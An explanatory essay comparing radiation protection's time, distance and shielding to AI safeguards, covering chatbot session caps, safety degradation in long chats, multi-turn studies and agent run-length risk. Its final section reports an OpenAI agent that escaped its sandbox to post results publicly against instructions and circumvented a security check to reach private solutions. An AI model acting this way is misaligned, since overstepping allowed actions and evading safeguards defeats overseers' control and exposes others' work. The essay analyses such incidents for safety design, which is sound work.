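# Time, distance and shielding applied to deployed AI systems

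## How time, distance and shielding protect people from radiation

Time, distance and shielding are the three basic measures for limiting a person's exposure to ionising radiation, which has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms and damage DNA. People near a radioactive object can shorten their stay, stand further away, or put something solid between themselves and the object. Hospitals, nuclear plants and fire services teach the three measures together. Each follows a simple formula, so a radiation safety officer can calculate before a job begins how much it will reduce exposure.

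Companies that run AI systems have adopted measures that resemble time, distance and shielding. They cap how long a conversation or task may last, keep models away from sensitive computers, and put filters between models and users. The comparison is more than a slogan only if these measures follow rules similar to those for radiation. There seems to be no literature on the comparison, so each case has to be judged separately. That requires first understanding the physics, including where its rules break down.

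### Three formulas and one example

All three measures reduce the dose, the total exposure a person receives. Dose is measured in sieverts, which account for both the energy the body absorbs and how much harm that type of radiation does to tissue. Everyday doses are measured in microsieverts (µSv), or millionths of a sievert. Natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays give the average person about 2,400 µSv a year.

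Time enters in the plainest way:

dose = dose rate × time

A radiation meter shows the dose rate at a given spot, usually in microsieverts (µSv) per hour. Dividing a worker's permitted dose by the dose rate gives the longest time they can stay there. A worker allowed 50 µSv for the day can spend half an hour in a place where the meter shows 100 µSv per hour. Because time is limited, crews rehearse a job on a mock-up before doing it near the radiation source.

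Distance works through geometry. Radiation from a small source spreads out evenly over a sphere, and the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so the intensity at distance d falls as

1/d²

At twice the distance a person receives a quarter of the dose rate, and at ten times the distance a hundredth. Close contact is therefore far worse than people might expect. A small source that gives 100 µSv per hour at one metre gives 10,000 times as much at one centimetre, or one sievert per hour. Holding it between the fingertips for ten seconds would deliver about 2,800 µSv to the skin there, more than a year of natural background radiation. Tongs reduce this dose by keeping the fingers farther from the source.

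Shielding removes a fixed fraction of the radiation for each unit of thickness. For X-rays and gamma rays the intensity behind a shield of thickness x falls as

e^(−μx)

where μ is a number that depends on the material and on the energy of the rays. A more convenient way to put the same fact is the half-value layer, the thickness that cuts the intensity by half, equal to 0.693/μ. For the gamma rays that accompany the decay of caesium-137 it is roughly 6 millimetres of lead, or 4 to 5 centimetres of concrete. Two half-value layers leave a quarter and ten leave about a thousandth. No thickness leaves exactly nothing. Alpha and beta particles are easier, since they have a limited range and a thin layer can stop them completely. According to CDC's *Radiation Safety*, a public guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, protective clothing shields emergency crews from both kinds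 of particle but does nothing against gamma rays.

Suppose a source gives 100 µSv per hour at one metre, and a technician plans to spend two hours there.

| Arrangement | Dose rate (µSv/h) | Time (h) | Dose (µSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 m, no shield | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Half the time | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Half the time, at 2 m | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Half the time, at 2 m, behind two half-value layers | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 |

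Together, the three measures have reduced the dose by a factor of 2 × 4 × 4, or 32. The factors multiply because no measure weakens another. Two half-value layers remove three quarters of the radiation that reaches them, whether the technician stands at one metre or five, for a minute or a day. Building a wall does not change the average rate at which caesium nuclei decay, so the technician can trust the product of the three factors.

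Long tongs and heavy aprons slow the work, which offsets some of the protection they give. If moving back to two metres doubles the length of the job, the dose is 50 µSv, not the 25 µSv in the table. Planners allow for this extra time. Doubling the distance still reduces the dose unless the job then takes at least four times as long.

### The linear model, dose limits and ALARA

How far a dose should be reduced depends on what small doses do to the body. Large doses burn the skin and cloud the lens of the eye, and most such effects occur only above a threshold dose. Cancer, by contrast, occurs at random, and a higher dose makes it more likely but not more severe. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations shape national rules around the world, introduced the distinction between these two kinds of effect in 1977.

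In the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the standard account of radiation's cancer risk, the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. If 100 millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) add a certain risk, 1 mSv adds a hundredth of it. Doses therefore add up over a working life and across people. If a foreman splits a two-hour job between two workers, each receives half the dose, but the expected number of cancers stays the same.

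The evidence that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose is good at high doses but weak at low ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, reviewed this evidence in a rule it proposed in 2026. Citing the ICRP, the NRC notes that cancer among atomic bomb survivors rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, the few deaths that a very small dose might add can't be distinguished from ordinary variation, because about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. Cells also repair damaged DNA, which may make small doses less harmful than the straight line implies. However, a 2020 analysis cited by the NRC concluded that the threshold for harm, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. There is no consensus on an alternative model.

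Regulators have based two kinds of rule on this model, the first of which is the dose limit. In the United States, a worker may receive 50 mSv a year (5 rem, the older unit used in American regulations) and a member of the public 1 mSv. The ICRP recommends a stricter limit for workers, averaging 20 mSv a year over five years, which the NRC declined to adopt in 1991. The NRC chose its own limit so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. Because the model assumes that every dose carries some risk, the limit marks how much risk the agency tolerates rather than the dose at which danger begins.

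The other rule is to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. If every reduction in dose also reduces risk, people should keep lowering their dose below the limit for as long as the effort is sensible. CDC's *Guidelines for ALARA* advises the public to avoid even a small exposure if it has no direct benefit, and to use time, distance and shielding to do so.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA from its regulations. An executive order of May 2025 had directed it to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, and the agency kept the model as the most suitable one available. In its announcement, NRC (2026) argued that ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". In the proposed rule, the agency argued at greater length that the word "reasonably" had gradually lost its force in practice, and that licensees had come to feel they had to use every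 available means of reducing dose.

A "graded approach" would replace ALARA with set duties at set doses. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) gives the main steps: training for workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year, individual monitoring above 0.5 rem, and the limit at 5 rem. Below the limit, a company could decline further protection because of cost. The draft gives an example threshold of $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people.

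The proposal keeps the numerical limits, as the agency says, but it would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their totals over several years stay within bounds, and it would allow higher public limits case by case. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had already complained that ALARA as practised meant minimising dose whatever the cost. Zhang reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, saw no technical or practical basis for the change. The NRC's draft analysis estimates savings of about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, which looks modest given the amount of argument.

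The fate of the radiation rule was unclear in early December 2026. It appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July, with comments due by 31 August, according to the National Law Review. Senator Patty Murray asked for more time, but the NRC's chairman refused in a letter of 21 August (Nieh, 2026). The last date for the rule on an NRC rulemaking schedule is 23 November, apparently the target for a final version. In late October, a separate rule on reactor licensing became the agency's first major reactor rule change under the executive order, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). News coverage to early December gave no sign that the radiation rule had also been finalized.

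The two camps can argue about whether $5,200 is the right price for a person-rem because they agree on what a person-rem is. Limits, triggers and ALARA all depend on a unit of exposure that people can measure and add up.

### Where the three measures fail

The multiplication in the example holds when the source is small and outside the body, and the shield is made of the right material. Radiation protection specialists have long experience with cases that don't meet these conditions.

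The worst case is radioactive material inside the body. Someone who inhales contaminated dust carries the source with them, so they cannot move away from it or put a shield in between. Alpha particles, which a sheet of paper can stop, from there deliver all their energy to living tissue. The exposure continues until the material decays or the body expels it, so US rules immediately add to a worker's record the full dose that an intake will deliver over the next fifty years. Respirators keep dust out of the lungs, and quick washing removes it from the skin before it can enter the body. If caesium does get in, the drug Prussian blue binds it in the gut and cuts the time the body takes to clear half of it from about 110 days to about 30.

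Distance gives less protection when the source is large. The 1/d² rule assumes that all the radiation comes from one point. Close to a long contaminated pipe, the dose rate falls only as 1/d, so moving from ten centimetres away to twenty halves it rather than quartering it. The 1/d² rule becomes accurate only well away from the pipe, and at three pipe lengths from its middle it is right to within about one per cent. On a wide stretch of contaminated ground, moving a few metres hardly helps, because there is as much contamination around the new position as around the old one.

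More radiation gets past a shield than the exponential formula predicts, because the formula includes only the rays that cross the material without hitting anything. Some of the others bounce off atoms in the shield and still reach the person at an angle. Engineers correct for these by multiplying the result by a "build-up factor", which grows with the thickness of the shield. Rays can also pass over the top of a wall and scatter off the air down to people behind it.

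Designers need to know what radiation a source emits, because a badly chosen shield can produce new radiation. Phosphorus-32, a common tracer in biology laboratories, emits fast electrons (beta particles). Lead stops them, but they give off X-rays as they slow sharply near its heavy atoms. By the usual approximation, about 5 per cent of the electrons' energy becomes X-rays. A centimetre of acrylic plastic stops the same electrons and turns well under 1 per cent of their energy into X-rays. Neutron shields can also produce radiation. Lead barely slows neutrons, while water or plastic slows them well but emits gamma rays as its hydrogen absorbs them, so a neutron shield often needs a second shield to block the gamma rays.

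### Haddon's ten strategies

Time, distance and shielding are a radiation-specific version of a more general scheme. William Haddon Jr., a physician who had led the first US federal road-safety agency, published it in 1973 as "Energy Damage and the Ten Countermeasure Strategies". Haddon treated injury as energy reaching a body in amounts or at rates the body cannot withstand, whether from a moving car, a fire, an electric cable or a radioactive source. The strategies range from controlling the energy at its source to dealing with the harm afterwards. The radiation examples here are illustrations, not Haddon's own.

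1. Do not create the hazard in the first place. (Use ultrasound where it will serve as well as an X-ray.)
2. Create less of it. (Use a weaker source.)
3. Prevent its release. (Seal the material in a steel capsule.)
4. Change the rate or the spread of the release. (Narrow the beam.)
5. Separate the hazard from people in time or space.
6. Put a material barrier between them.
7. Change the surface that people come into contact with. (Padding on a dashboard is the plainest case; radiation has no close equivalent.)
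8. Make the person or the structure more resistant. (Iodine tablets fill the thyroid before radioactive iodine can.)
9. Detect the damage quickly and stop it spreading. (Alarming dosimeters, decontamination, Prussian blue.)
10. Repair and rehabilitate.

Time, distance and shielding occupy only the fifth and sixth places in Haddon's list. By separation in time, Haddon meant keeping people and hazard from being in the same place at the same moment, as a traffic light does with cars and pedestrians, whereas a radiation worker still enters the field but leaves sooner. Haddon also held that the greater the energy is relative to what people can withstand, the earlier in the list the countermeasure must come. Someone who can use only time, distance and shielding has already accepted that the source exists, its strength, and that it is emitting.

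Haddon first set out the list in a 1970 paper, "On the Escape of Tigers". A tiger fits the scheme awkwardly because, unlike a lump of caesium, it will try to get out of its cage.

### What AI might borrow from nuclear safety

The closest published attempt to apply nuclear protection to AI concerns reactors and does not cover time, distance and shielding. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) examined "defence in depth", the practice of using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one. They open with a 1961 accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which a B-52 broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence, and the fall and the aircraft's break-up defeated three of its four safety mechanisms.

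Ee and colleagues thought that three principles of reactor safety carry over to AI. Layers of protection should be independent, so that one event cannot defeat several. They should be diverse in design, in case one type has an undiscovered flaw. There should also be spares. The layers at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan were not independent, and a single tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several of the backup batteries.

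Ee and colleagues were much more doubtful about specific nuclear measures. Reactor hardware behaves predictably enough for engineers to estimate how often a part will fail, but software failures come from the design of the whole system and are hard to estimate this way. Reactors come in a few well-studied types and their accidents follow a familiar course, from a melting core to the spread of radioactive material, whereas AI systems have many designs and many ways to go wrong. Operators can also return a reactor to a safe state by shutting it down. They recommended cybersecurity as the better model, partly because its defenders, like those of AI systems, face opponents who search for weak points.

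Their reasons are directly relevant to the three measures. A half-value layer is useful because it has been measured and does not change, so lead that halves a beam today will also halve it tomorrow. A software filter that blocks half of all harmful requests today may block far fewer once people learn how to phrase them, and a second filter built the same way may miss the same ones. This argument is about software in general and does not rule out that a particular limit or barrier for AI behaves as regularly as lead. Only examining specific cases can show whether any does.

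### Five questions for each case

In radiation protection, the source is the object that emits the radiation. With AI, the source may be the model itself or an attacker who works through the model, and a measure that works against one can be useless against the other.

The technician in the example is both the person at risk and the person who steps back. When an AI system is the hazard, those exposed may be the user in the conversation, a company whose website the model can reach, or members of the public who have never used the system, and they may have no say in how long the exposure lasts or how close it comes.

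Applying these principles to AI systems requires an equivalent of radiation dose. It has to be something that accumulates and can be counted, such as turns of a conversation, hours of unsupervised work or attempts by an attacker. It also has to track the harm. Under the linear model of radiation risk, twice the dose means twice the added risk. A count of messages might have that property, or the harm might all come from a single message after a thousand innocuous ones.

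A radioactive source such as caesium does not react to the protection used against it, but an attacker who runs into a barrier can look for a way round it. A model working towards a goal may do so as well.

The effects of protective measures multiply if each measure still removes the same fraction of the dose when the others are in place. Two half-value layers of shielding, for example, remove three quarters of the dose at any distance and for any length of stay. With an AI system, if a time limit only leads an attacker to split the work into shorter pieces, or a filter makes its operators confident enough to connect the model to more systems, the combined protection is weaker than multiplying the separate effects would suggest.

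## Limits on chatbot sessions, from Bing Chat to ChatGPT

In February 2023 Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its new chatbot, Bing Chat, less than two weeks after releasing it. Microsoft had built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology, added it to its search engine and opened it to a limited group of testers. In long conversations its replies included angry refusals to continue, claims to be sentient and, in one case, a plea for help, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

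Microsoft's post on the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions and mentioned that a few had lasted two hours. It said that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in a very long session, and that it tended to adopt the tone of the messages it received, so a user who kept provoking it got provocative replies. On 17 February the company limited chats to 5 turns a session and 50 a day. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic because, Microsoft said, the context "needs to be cleared so the model won't get confused".

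A language model does not remember a conversation between replies. For each reply, the software feeds it the conversation so far as part of its context, the text it works from. An insult on turn 3 and the model's own odd answer on turn 4 are therefore still part of its input on turn 20. Clearing the context returns the model to its starting condition, which is also the one Microsoft knew best. The company admitted that its internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions.

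### What the caps cost and what became of them

The caps seemed much tighter than necessary, since they limited sessions to a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. Most people lost little, because by Microsoft's count the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. The caps mainly affected people who used the chatbot for longer work, and they complained at once. Five days later, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users wanted longer chats back, and raised the caps to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. It also promised to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily total.

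The caps rose further, to 10 and 120 by 8 March (Digital Trends), 20 and 200 by the end of that month (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023), and 30 and 300 on 1 June. Okemwa noted in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* that this was still too few for technical users who wanted to produce long documents. In September, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin told people asking for 40 or 50 turns that nobody reached 30. He wrote that by then the cap served mainly to slow down bots and to remind people to start afresh when they changed the subject (OnMSFT, *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30*, 2023). In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) removed both caps for paying business customers of Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat.

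By June 2023, Microsoft was allowing sessions twice as long as the ones that had first gone wrong, so something other than the cap must have been keeping the chatbot well behaved. Yusuf Mehdi, another executive, attributed the March increase to engineering progress on the quality of the chats. Microsoft had also stopped Bing Chat from discussing itself at about the time it introduced the caps, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, so nobody can tell how much of the early improvement came from shorter sessions. The cap seems to have been a stopgap that gave the engineers time to change the source.

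Copilot still has some limit on conversation length. In the forum thread *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* (Zhamatix, 2024), a user complained in January 2026 that Copilot had cut off a search through six months of email just before reaching the answer, and that the work had to start again. Another contributor wrote that Microsoft publishes no figure for the limit and that administrators cannot change it.

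### Why fifty turns are not ten times five

For a radiation worker, ten visits of five minutes add up to the same dose as one visit of fifty. Bing Chat did not work this way, because the risk seems to have grown as a session went on and fallen back once the context was empty. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of a bad reply is c on the first turn, 2c on the second, and so on. One session of 50 turns then yields on average

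(1 + 2 + … + 50) × c = 1,275c

bad replies. Ten sessions of 5 turns yield 10 × 15c, or 150c, less than an eighth as many for the same amount of use. If the chance were the same on every turn, splitting the session would change nothing.

The daily cap resembled the time rule in radiation protection, which limits a technician's exposure to caesium without making the caesium any weaker. It could reduce bad replies only in proportion to use. The session cap acted on the source itself, because clearing the context made the chatbot calmer.

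A limit meant to protect the person has to work differently, because someone who spends six hours with a chatbot in five-turn sessions starts with a fresh context each time but has still spent six hours with it. OpenAI introduced a very mild limit of this kind in August 2025, when ChatGPT began to show a pop-up during long sessions asking whether it was a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company argued that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The reminder doesn't change the context, so a user who takes a break and returns to the same conversation will find the model as it was.

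Limits for children are stricter. Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Such limits apply to each service separately, so a teenager can move to another chatbot or open a second account, much as companies that copy models spread their queries over many accounts.

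Little evidence shows whether reminders work. When OpenAI described its progress on conversations with people in distress in October 2025, it listed the reminders along with new training, wider access to crisis hotlines and rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. Any improvement could have come from the other three changes.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A more serious problem than rude replies came up in August 2025, when Matt and Maria Raine, a Californian couple, sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in it. A company spokesperson responded that ChatGPT's safeguards, such as directing people to crisis hotlines, work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". DW and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As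 Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* both carried the statement. In an example from OpenAI quoted by Information Age, ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period offer an answer that breaks its rules.

OpenAI made this admission about its own product while facing a lawsuit, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But it gave no failure rate and did not say at what session length the weakening begins, so a safety officer could not use the statement to set a limit.

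The most careful measurements of how conversation length affects a model come from ordinary tasks, where answers are easy to mark right or wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took instructions that models usually handle well and cut them into pieces. In one example, a school maths problem about a man who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs becomes five short messages, the first asking only how much profit a friend made. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In comparison runs, the model got everything in one message. Across both kinds of run, the researchers, from Microsoft and Salesforce, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents.

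Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces across several messages, by 39 per cent on average. The same pieces in a single message scored 95 per cent as well as the original instruction, so rewording did not cause the drop. The models lost little of their ability, since their best runs were only about 16 per cent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models guessing details that the user has not yet given, offering a complete answer too early, and then building on that answer even after later messages contradict it.

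The mistaken answer stays in the context and affects everything after it, much as inhaled radioactive dust keeps irradiating the lungs, though the answer is easier to remove. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to combine all their requirements into one instruction, then paste that instruction into a new chat. Repeating the earlier messages inside the old conversation helped less, and lowering the randomness of the model's output did not solve the problem.

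### Turns as a unit of dose

If turns acted like a dose, more turns should do more damage. Laban and colleagues tested this by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and giving them to two OpenAI models. Most of the damage came early. With GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points out of 100 with whole instructions, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew from 32 to 45 to 65 points over the first three steps and then stopped growing.

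A cap of five turns would therefore have prevented rather little of this. The researchers warn that they chose unusually complex instructions, and that a more varied set would probably show a gentler slope. They also call the study a stress test, with a simulated user and short texts, and think real conversations may go worse. The study did not directly test the weakening of OpenAI's safeguards, which could follow a quite different curve. It is still evidence against using turns as a general unit. Two messages that each hold half of a request can do more harm than many messages that each hold a separate, complete one.

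*LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026) summarizes a Microsoft Research preprint that put 19 models through 20 successive edits of a document. The best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. The losses came from rare but catastrophic failures, so the average is little help in predicting when a particular document will be ruined. If every edit had removed the same share, about 1.4 per cent, an editor could calculate a safe number of edits the way one calculates the thickness of a lead shield.

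Laban's team repeated the multi-turn test in 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming.

Others have tried to remove the cause of the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to misread intentions rather than missing ability, and adds a second component that rewrites the user's vague messages as explicit instructions before the main model sees them. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used training alone, teaching a model to give the same answers when information arrives in pieces as when it arrives all at once. Small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message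 performance. If the method also works on the largest models, a cap on turns would be much less useful for tasks like these. Microsoft's experience with Bing Chat had also suggested that fixing the model reduces the need for a cap.

### Hours of use and the person at the keyboard

Limits on how long a person uses a chatbot rest on separate evidence, about people rather than models. In the largest experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use.

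The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a subject of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked). Across all forms and subjects, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, had more problematic use and saw less of other people.

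However, participants were not randomly assigned different amounts of time. They chose how long to stay beyond the five minutes, and some may have stayed longer because their month was going badly. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that cannot rule out a change during the month. Some of the variation in time came from the study's design, since people averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could be due to the season. A direct test of time limits would have to randomly assign people different daily limits.

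Participants in the chatbot trial also spent little time on it, averaging just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Character.AI's two hours and California's three are far outside that range. Because the trial covers only low doses, the doubt is about high doses, rather than low ones as with radiation. Even assuming that time is the cause, anyone setting a limit in hours has to guess whether the pattern continues at that level of use.

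Minutes may also be too crude a measure of exposure. At average levels of use, people who used either voice mode were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. This advantage faded with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice saw less of other people and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Nobody has a way to weight minutes of different kinds of conversation, as the sievert does for doses of different kinds of radiation.

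### Warning signs that a reset would erase

Clearing the context can erase warning signs, which mattered little when the worst outcome was rude replies from a search engine. A person might show signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, then start a new one and ask for information that would look harmless coming from anyone else. The request looks harmless to the model too, because its new context contains none of the earlier signs.

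OpenAI's answer is to carry a little information from one conversation to the next. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single long conversation.

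In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, the gains were 50 and 16 per cent respectively. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The gains are hard to judge because OpenAI built these tests around difficult cases and did not publish the starting rates. If the gains are relative, 39 per cent could mean a rise from 20 per cent safe responses to 28, or from 60 to 83.

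The summaries work somewhat like a radiation worker's dose badge, which keeps its running total between shifts. Bing Chat's reset was like wiping the badge after each shift. That was reasonable when the danger came from the model's own muddled context, but it would be a mistake when the danger lies in what the user has been revealing over several days. Unless something like a summary survives the reset, a session cap removes the information needed by a safeguard that detects gradual signs, so the protection from the two does not simply multiply, as it does with distance and lead.

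A radiation badge is a much better instrument than a safety summary because it measures energy, while the summary is a model's judgement of what a person meant. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored on average 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which can affect how ChatGPT treats someone later. The comparison also fits self-harm better than harm to others. In a self-harm case, the summary is about the person at risk, as a badge reading is. When a user may be planning to hurt someone else, the summary records suspicions about the user, and the person at risk is outside the conversation.

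A radiation badge tracks an individual worker's dose, so employers can add up the doses that worker receives at different sites. ChatGPT's safety summaries stay with OpenAI, so a user in crisis who switches to another company's chatbot starts there with no record.

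## OpenAI's long-running agent of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company had built the model as an agent, which uses tools over many steps to do things like run code or use websites. A chatbot waits for its user after every reply, but an agent's run, the period in which it works without a person stepping in, can last hours, days or even weeks. The obvious way to limit a run is therefore to limit how long it lasts.

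OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes limited, monitored use of the model by the company's own staff. The model did things that OpenAI had not caught in its tests before deployment, and the company withdrew it until it had rebuilt the safeguards.

### What the model did

One incident happened during an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from affecting anything outside it. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub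 submission when the sandbox blocked it. The new model kept trying for an hour, got out of the sandbox and posted its work.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The disclosure did little harm and arguably helped the contest, but stopping the run could not undo it.

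In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem for which other systems had already submitted successful but private solutions. The model tried to get those solutions, but an automated security check blocked it. It then got around the check and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so.

Neither incident involved an attacker, so the source was the model. The exposed parties were OpenAI, which lost control of a result, and whoever had submitted the private solutions.

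OpenAI paused access after several incidents of this kind. An employee who posts as "roon" thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though this slowed its own research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, wrote that the pause was good news but that it was bad news that such a step counted as good news.

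### A constant risk per hour

The simplest model of risk over a run comes from radioactive decay. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of an unwanted act in every hour, whatever has happened before. The chance of at least one such act in t hours is then

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate per hour. OpenAI gave no such rate for its model, so take 0.1 per cent an hour purely as an illustration. The chance is about 0.1 per cent after one hour, 2.4 per cent after a day and 15 per cent after a week. It reaches one half after 29 days.

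If the rate is constant, hours of running time are a good unit of dose. Doubling the hours doubles the expected number of unwanted acts, and ten agents working for one hour carry the same risk as one agent working for ten hours. Even then, unlike the decay rate of caesium, λ would depend on outside conditions, since the same agent takes more actions per hour on faster computers. The formula also counts every unwanted act equally, whether it is a stray command or a leak.

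The evidence on how risk changes during a run comes from the related question of how often agents fail at their tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on 170 tasks sorted by how long they take a human. Under a constant rate, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has a 50 per cent chance of completing each hour's work. The best model in the data succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks. Given the first figure, a constant rate predicts 80 per cent success on 19-minute tasks, and the difference is within the margin of error.

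Ord dropped the idea in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted the same kind of data with a formula in which the rate can change:

1 − e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For AI agents, the estimate of k was about 0.6, and Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they continue.

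*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) soon undermined that conclusion too, by proving that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 1 an hour and the other half a rate of 0.1. The average is 0.55 at the start. After three hours, nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining attempts is about 0.16, although no task has become easier. Running each task several times helps to separate differences in difficulty from changes within a task, since hard tasks fail repeatedly. Zhao reports that an anonymous team made this correction on METR's data and found that the rate rises.

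Zhao also ran four experiments in which two openly available models had to complete either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In every experiment, accuracy on the steps common to both versions was lower in the longer one. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. A safety test on short runs may therefore be a poor guide to long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested nine models, goes further and says that a pass at a benchmark's usual length reveals almost nothing about what happens twenty steps later.

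### When shorter runs help

As with Bing Chat's sessions, the value of capping the length of a run depends on whether the rate of unwanted acts rises or falls during the run. If an agent has a 15 per cent chance of an unwanted act in a week-long run, splitting the week into seven day-long runs, each with a fresh start, would lower that chance when the rate rises during a run and raise it when the rate falls.

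| Rate of unwanted acts during a run | One run of a week | Seven runs of a day |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 15% | 31% |
| Stays constant (k = 1) | 15% | 15% |
| Rises in proportion to time (k = 2) | 15% | 2.4% |

The new possibility here is that the rate falls during a run, which would make shorter runs about twice as dangerous because the agent would always be in its early, riskiest phase. The 0.6 figure comes from failed tasks measured in human working time, so it can't simply be applied to unwanted acts measured in clock time.

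The speedrun incident does not fit a constant rate well. An agent has no reason to leave its sandbox until the sandbox blocks something it is trying to do, and then the risk jumps. The risk dropped again with earlier models because they gave up, but it stayed high with the new model for as long as it kept trying.

The agent's chance of success on each attempt may have risen during that hour. Suppose an agent has twenty things to try, only one of which works, and it remembers what it has tried. Its first attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of working. After ten failures the next attempt has a 1 in 10 chance, and after nineteen the last is certain to work. We can't confirm this from a single incident, since a lucky guess after an hour of random attempts would look the same from outside. But an agent's failed attempts normally stay in its context, so some learning is likely.

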